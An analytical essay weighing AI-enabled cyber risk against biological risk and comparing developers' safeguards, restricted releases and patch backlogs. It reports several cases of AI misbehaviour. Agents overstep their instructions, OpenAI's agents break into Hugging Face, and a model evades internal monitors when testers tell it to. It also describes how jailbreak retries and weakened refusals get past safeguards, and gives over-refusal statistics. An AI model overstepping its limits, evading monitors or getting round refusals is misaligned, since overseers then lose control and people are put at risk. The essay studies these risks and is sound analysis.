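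The nearest biological equivalent for now is probably an agent that oversteps its instructions in legitimate research. Homeland Security Newswire raises this possibility for agents with broad goals, outside tools and weak supervision. Such an agent might design something hazardous because it helped with the assigned task, and staff might then make it without noticing the danger. As laboratories automate more of their work, people will have fewer chances to notice. The second route is already causing harm in cyber but is still only a possibility in biology.

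### A worked example of expected harm

Expected damage is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from each success. The rarer danger can therefore still account for most of the expected damage if its successes do enough damage.

| Invented figures | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10,000 | 5 |
| Chance that each succeeds | 1% | 0.1% |
| Damage from each success | $1 million | $10 trillion |
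| Expected damage a year | $100 million | $50 billion |
| Expected damage if AI triples the success rates | $300 million | $150 billion |
| Increase | $200 million | $100 billion |

Tripling the success rates does 500 times as much expected damage in biology. Yet the chance of even one successful biological attack in a year, after the increase, is only

1 − 0.997⁵ ≈ 1.5%.

Successful cyberattacks would rise from about 100 a year to about 300, and insurers and security companies would soon notice. In biology, most likely no attack would succeed in any given year. Even at the tripled rate, the chance of going 46 years without a successful attack would be about 50%, so people could reasonably believe for decades that the danger had not changed.

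The same lack of evidence makes the biological estimate unreliable. If the real chance of success were 1 in 500,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, expected biological damage would fall to $100 million a year, the same as for cyber. Experience would probably not show which figure was right. With five attempts a year for 50 years and a success rate of 1 in 1,000, there would still be a 78% chance that all 250 attempts failed.

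The cyber figures have a different weakness. They assume that each attack succeeds or fails separately and hurts one victim, but many organisations use the same software. According to ChinaTalk, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in widely used open-source code that experts had considered secure. An attacker who found such a flaw first could use it against everyone who ran the code, perhaps with an attack that spread by itself, as NotPetya did.

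Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million organisations use the same program, and that one self-spreading attack costs each of them $1 million. The total would be $1 trillion. If the chance of such an attack were 5% a year, it would add

5% × $1 trillion = $50 billion

to expected cyber damage, as much as the whole biological total before the increase. Tripling that chance would add another $100 billion, which also matches biology.

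Assuming an attack that large is very pessimistic, since it would cost about a hundred times as much as NotPetya. But in the example, even one attack on NotPetya's scale would do as much damage as a century of ordinary attacks. The average cyberattack is therefore a poor guide to the total danger, which depends heavily on how often a single flaw affects many victims at once and whether they can disconnect or patch in time.

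Measuring both dangers in dollars hides the difference between economic damage and deaths. A survey reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. A trillion-dollar cyberattack would cause ten times that much damage without necessarily killing anyone. Most people would consider a million deaths far worse.

### Why biology may be the graver danger

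In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that mass killing requires both motive and ability, and that the two seldom occur in the same person. Someone who could make a pandemic virus today probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed person who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and discipline. Amodei fears that a capable model would give that person the skills of a trained virologist.

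There have been exceptions. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government researcher with access to secure laboratories, was solely responsible, according to CTC Sentinel (2026). In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people in the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve gas. Neither attack used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks this was because the attackers couldn't make or obtain one.

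Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The laboratory trial with 153 novices, published the following month, did not settle the question. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues that models can already guide motivated users towards a weapon. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the effect of today's chatbots on biosecurity relatively limited, according to a Greek summary on enikos.gr of a *New York Times* analysis. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told *The Irish Times* that scientists had not reached a consensus.

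Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that few people may want to use a biological weapon even if they could. It might infect the attacker, it is hard to aim at particular victims, and it doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Someone unstable might also lose patience during the months of work.

He replies that this is flimsy protection. Ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the 11 September hijackers were, and a rare motive "only has to materialize once". He doesn't expect an attack as soon as one becomes possible, but sees a serious risk over several years and across millions of people.

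I think this combination of scale and slow response is the best argument for prioritising biology. The argument holds even if an attack is unlikely, as long as the chance is more than negligible, but nobody can reliably measure that chance. The open letter about AI-derived biological weapons that Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and other industry leaders signed in June 2026 shows that the worry is widely shared, but it adds little evidence about the odds.

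### Why cyber may be more pressing

The argument for treating cyber as urgent is that it is already causing harm. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote in June 2026 that models posed very real cyber risks and that biological risks "may soon follow". A government that settled the biological question before dealing with cyber would be neglecting attacks already under way.

Defenders also have little time to prepare. CSIS expects, in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, that malicious actors will soon have frontier models that can find unknown vulnerabilities. In *A Mythos moment?*, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), economists writing for the Bank for International Settlements, write that AI strengthens both attack and defence, but warn that the costs may favour attackers. A defender has to find and fix many flaws in systems that must keep running, while an attacker may need to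 find only one.

People can also check the results of work on cyber. A company that patches a flaw, for example, can confirm that the exploit no longer works. Amodei gave the better prospects for defence as a reason to concentrate less on cyber, but they are also a reason to spend money on it now. If defenders can keep up, delay would waste that opportunity.

There is now less reason to think that human skill limits the danger. Early users of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 found in May 2026 that people still had to direct the models and check their results, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). In AISI's December tests, however, newer models took over a well-defended simulated network without that help.

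Cyber is probably the more immediate danger and biology the potentially worse catastrophe. That doesn't determine how to divide a budget between them, because a later danger can still need early work. If a vaccine programme takes years, it has to begin years before the attack. A RAND report described in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) calls the biological risk potentially catastrophic but manageable if governments, scientists, health services and technology companies develop safeguards.

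### Will biology have its own sudden jump?

Some specialists expect biology to follow cyber soon. Jason Hausenloy, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, told The Irish Times that he expected "a Mythos moment for AI and Bio", and possibly a serious incident, within a year. Buchanan gave no date but was confident that one would come. He called it fortunate that cyber was coming first, because people could learn from it.

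His main reason is that Mythos Preview is a general-purpose system. If better reasoning made it unexpectedly good at hacking, the same improvement could make a later model unexpectedly good at biology. This is plausible, but success in biology also depends on steps that better reasoning may not help with.

Take the earlier ten-step example, in which someone who gets each step right 70% of the time succeeds in about 3% of attempts. Suppose the task is now laboratory work, with five steps that depend on knowledge and five on skill at the bench. If a model made every knowledge step certain to succeed, the chance would rise to

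0.7⁵ ≈ 17%.

That is a sixfold jump, large enough to matter a great deal. But further gains in knowledge would add nothing, because the bench work would still fail as often as before. The biological danger could therefore jump suddenly and then stall until models became better at coaching people through the physical work or robots took over more of it. In cyber, a better model can improve all ten steps.

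The jump might also come from a different kind of model. The New York Times analysis suggests that experts worry more about systems trained directly on DNA and other biological data than about chatbots. These systems can already write genomes for viable viruses that have never existed in nature. The War on the Rocks article expresses doubt that AI can invent a virus from nothing, and argues that the best defence is still the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses.

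Developers may not recognise a jump in a model's ability to help someone make biological weapons when it happens. A sudden rise in scores on written biology tests would be hard to interpret, since earlier rises did not lead to a clear benefit in the laboratory. Proof as clear as the proof in cyber might not come until there is an attack.

Experience with cyber is most useful as a warning about how fast AI progresses in general and how a company behaves when a model surprises it. At a Claude science event in June 2026, Amodei said the industry had benefited from seeing this happen in cyber first. That experience is much less useful for estimating how many people would attempt a biological attack or how quickly a health service could respond.

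In *What can cybersecurity learn from biosecurity?*, Corn suggests that computer security could also learn from how biosafety oversight works. He draws on his time on a university biosafety committee, which oversaw many laboratories with specialised equipment. He was responding to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that argued the opposite.

The difference may matter most for international rules. Sulmeyer told ChinaTalk that Israeli colleagues once warned him that work on norms for cyber operations had started too late, after governments had become invested in using such operations. Treaties already ban the development of biological weapons, and Amodei, who is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI, sees some chance of restraint in biology because even dictatorships don't want large bioterrorist attacks. Buchanan doubts that norms would stop groups outside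 governments.

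## How do the safeguards for cyber and biology differ?

In biology, developers mostly block dangerous subjects for everyone and make exceptions for a few vetted researchers. In cyber, access depends more on who is asking, because defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers, and a model that refuses everyone can't help defenders fix them. Cyber safeguards also start earlier, during the model's training.

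### What a refusal costs

When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, guardrails on advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, misclassified its attempts to reverse-engineer the attack as an attempted exploit and blocked them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many other defenders were also seeing high refusal rates across frontier models that summer.

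Refusing a legitimate request usually does less damage in biology than in cybersecurity. When a model refuses to help a biologist, the research slows down, but refusing to help a software company's security team can leave a flaw unpatched that attackers could soon exploit. Most biologists also never need the material that developers block, while almost every software company has flaws it needs to find.

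Even so, the cost to biology isn't zero, particularly for people who study dangerous viruses or develop vaccines against them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a hint of its size. One test has 156 questions about what went wrong in laboratory procedures that PhD scientists had used themselves. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. If the adjustment simply leaves out the questions Astra refused, it answered

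48.4 ÷ 63.5 ≈ 76%

of them and refused about a quarter. A working virologist would notice that.

### Which requests to block

Anthropic sorts risky cyber requests into three classes. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives an example of each and a plan for future publicly available models.

| Class | How often the purpose is harmless | Example | Plan for general release |
|---|---|---|---|
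| Prohibited use | Very rarely | Writing a computer worm | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Sometimes, but an attacker could do significant harm | Developing an exploit | Block in many or most cases |
| Dual use | Frequently | Finding vulnerabilities | No blocking announced |

For Mythos Preview itself, Anthropic monitored all three classes and blocked none of them, because only vetted partners had access.

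High-risk dual use is the hardest class to handle. Defenders write exploits too, because a working exploit can convince a maintainer that a bug is serious and help a company with hundreds of bugs decide which to fix first. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program therefore lets security professionals do this work without some of the usual safeguards.

Since activating its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, Anthropic has used classifiers for biology, which are separate programs that check the user's messages and the model's answers and stop the exchange if they contain a narrow range of weapons-related material. The cyber monitors on Mythos Preview grew out of similar work. OpenAI also runs classifiers, and it trains its models to refuse requests in many of the most sensitive areas of biology. To test Astra's abilities in those areas, OpenAI had to use a version without the refusals.

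Both companies have allowed exceptions. Anthropic's policy let it relax the ASL-3 filters for trusted users, and in 2025 OpenAI offered a less restricted GPT-5 to vetted institutions in fields such as biodefence. Vetting is probably easier in biology than in cybersecurity, because someone with a good reason to work on a dangerous pathogen usually belongs to an institution that already supervises the work, while a hobbyist working alone may find a serious flaw in Linux.

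### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start with Mythos Preview. The partners were about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, and the terms allowed them to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity work.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

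Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Mythos Preview built an exploit for wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices. The exploit would let an attacker forge certificates, so a fake bank website could look genuine to a customer. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its open-source findings as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these by May. About 91% were real vulnerabilities, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them.

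### Astra and Daybreak

OpenAI chose to release Astra widely and restrict only its advanced cyber abilities. It controls access to those through Daybreak, a programme for defenders that it divided into two tiers in August. As OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains, Daybreak Blue removed the system-level guardrails from general-purpose models for approved defensive work. Daybreak Red added models trained specifically for security research.

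OpenAI measured how often its models completed the riskiest requests, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with the Blue tier. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through the Red tier, completed 95.0%. Blue is useful for reviewing code or analysing malware, but it hardly changes what a user can do with exploits.

When OpenAI announced Astra's safeguards on 1 September, it said a small group of testers would get the advanced abilities first, with access through Blue to follow. According to Fortune (2026), the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

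The wider access has been slow to arrive. According to OpenAI's help page at the end of November, Astra kept its standard safeguards under Blue unless the user belonged to an organisation with Red approval. Individuals could not apply for Red. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red in all cases. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Astra with Blue refused every task on one test of remote exploits, while the more restricted GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%.

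OpenAI also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks. On the company's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, almost a fivefold improvement. The comparison may flatter Astra, because the system card says its fixed jailbreak prompts were designed to beat earlier models. An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would work is

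1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

In practice, repeated attempts might be blocked by classifiers or get the account flagged, and OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky.

OpenAI warned that its checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. Users of ChatGPT and Codex may be able to review a paused action and continue, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops.

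In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz describes a user whose experience supports both sides of the argument about access. Max Justicz, a robotics entrepreneur with a hobbyist's interest in security, used GPT-5.6 Sol through Blue to find a flaw that could let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. The model took two hours to find the flaw, which Justicz reported and the maintainers fixed. But he had joined Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence, which a malicious user could also do. He later complained that OpenAI had "nerfed" Blue, making it worse at finding vulnerabilities.

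### Safeguards before release

Checking customers doesn't protect outsiders from a model still in training. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research environments where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. Its two-week training pause covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

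On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cyber, and it paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's largest planned training run and many of those jobs were still on hold eleven days later.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but in its September account it said it had paused training after the incident to strengthen its systems. Both statements could be true, since the evidence about Astra arrived while that work was under way.

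Concerns about biology had not led to such a pause. When OpenAI's models approached its High threshold for biology in June 2025, the company strengthened its safeguards, expanded testing and brought in outside experts. Those steps made sense for a danger that comes mainly from users.

OpenAI now isolates risky training more strictly, and automated systems watch for unauthorised behaviour and alert staff who can stop the work. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Before staff could use Astra widely, it also had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its limits.

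Monitoring can also fail. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to, although in ordinary tests it was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. OpenAI therefore can't rely on monitoring in place of a well-behaved model or a secure environment.

### Does a restricted release buy time to patch?

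The case for restricted release is that defenders can use a powerful model to find and fix flaws before attackers get one as good. How much this helps depends on how long the head start lasts and how much defenders fix in that time.

AISI has estimated the head start by comparing open-weight models with older closed ones, in tests described in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On simulated networks, the gap was about seven months. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer scenarios. AISI also noted that the real gap may be slightly smaller because it had not tuned the open models for the tests.

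Those estimates covered models from before the big improvement of April 2026, and AISI did not know whether open models would match that improvement as quickly. An early answer came in August with GLM-5.3, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on V8 flaws, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily explain. One benchmark doesn't establish that the models are equally dangerous, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese company that made GLM-5.3. But the result suggests that the head start over open models in writing exploits was close to the short end of AISI's range.

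Another comparison also found a small gap. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report, says that an open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks in two network tests by the evaluation company Vals, while OpenAI's best restricted cyber model completed 81%.

Once a model's weights are public, access controls no longer work. AISI found that retrying a task was enough to get past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals. Anthropic weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while leaving it able to do most ordinary tasks. The same would apply to refusals about biology. Filtering dangerous material from the training data is one of the few safeguards that remain in a downloaded model, and it seems better suited to biology than to hacking.

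Defenders have been much slower to fix flaws than to find them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious open-source flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. Anthropic said that maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that its count probably missed some patches. But it acknowledged that its reports were adding to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. It says serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average, which presumably excludes those not yet patched.

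The backlog remained large over the summer. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public records for the security company VulnCheck nearly five months after the launch. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings and had sent about 2,550 to maintainers. Its detailed ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard said 421, so maintainers had fixed somewhere between 8% and 17% of what they had received. At that rate of reporting, about 510 a month, the rest would take

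(26,153 − 2,550) ÷ 510 ≈ 46 months

to reach maintainers, far longer than any estimate of the head start.

That calculation overstates the problem, because many of the findings are minor or will turn out to be false. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Fixing the worst flaws in the most widely used programs first would help a lot. But most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had found by the time GLM-5.3 came out were probably still unfixed.

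Companies with paid staff can patch vulnerabilities much faster than open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's product for scanning a company's own code, used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. More recently, OpenAI sent Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, which should save them some work, though someone still has to check each patch.

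Attackers can also use a finished patch to find the flaw it fixes, which endangers anyone who is slow to install it. In another of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash received public information about a recently disclosed Chrome vulnerability and another known flaw. It combined them into a working exploit with 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40 in model usage. Putting off an update for a month gives an attacker plenty of time to build such an exploit.

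Restricted release has therefore given useful time to organisations such as Mozilla, but much less to small groups of volunteers who maintain software. A delay of a few months would help even less in biology, because vaccines and other defences can take years to prepare.

### Who gets left out

Restricted access tends to favour large firms. In April, Mythos Preview was available to organisations that were already well defended, but not to small hospitals or independent researchers. OpenAI says it wants Daybreak to reach organisations of every size, but Fernholz reports that only "thousands" of security professionals take part. Small users benefit indirectly when a flaw is fixed in a widely used program, but they have no comparable help with their own networks or with software that no large company uses.

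Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that such restrictions make everyone less safe. He says defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack. He also says skilled attackers could already get into almost any organisation and will avoid closed models where the developer can watch and block them. He would make the best closed models widely available, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, made a similar argument about defenders in a July letter opposing a ban on open-weight models.

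Saxe is probably right that broad access would help organisations that can fix their own code. Glasswing's experience suggests it would help open-source software less, because maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. Saxe's argument also applies more to skilled attackers than to unskilled ones, who stand to gain the most from a model that can do the difficult parts for them.

Critics also doubt that holding back one model achieves much when similar ones are on sale. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objects that Anthropic has withheld the details needed to check its claims. Mythos Preview had a clearer lead in writing exploits, but it wasn't far ahead of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public with safeguards.

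In May, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview safely. OpenAI concluded that its own safeguards were sufficient and released Astra less than four months later. If the safeguards hold, the public can use a Critical model for ordinary work without getting its most dangerous skills. Attackers who bypassed the safeguards could get those skills from Astra without waiting for an open-weight model to catch up, and Anthropic's caution with Mythos Preview would not stop them.
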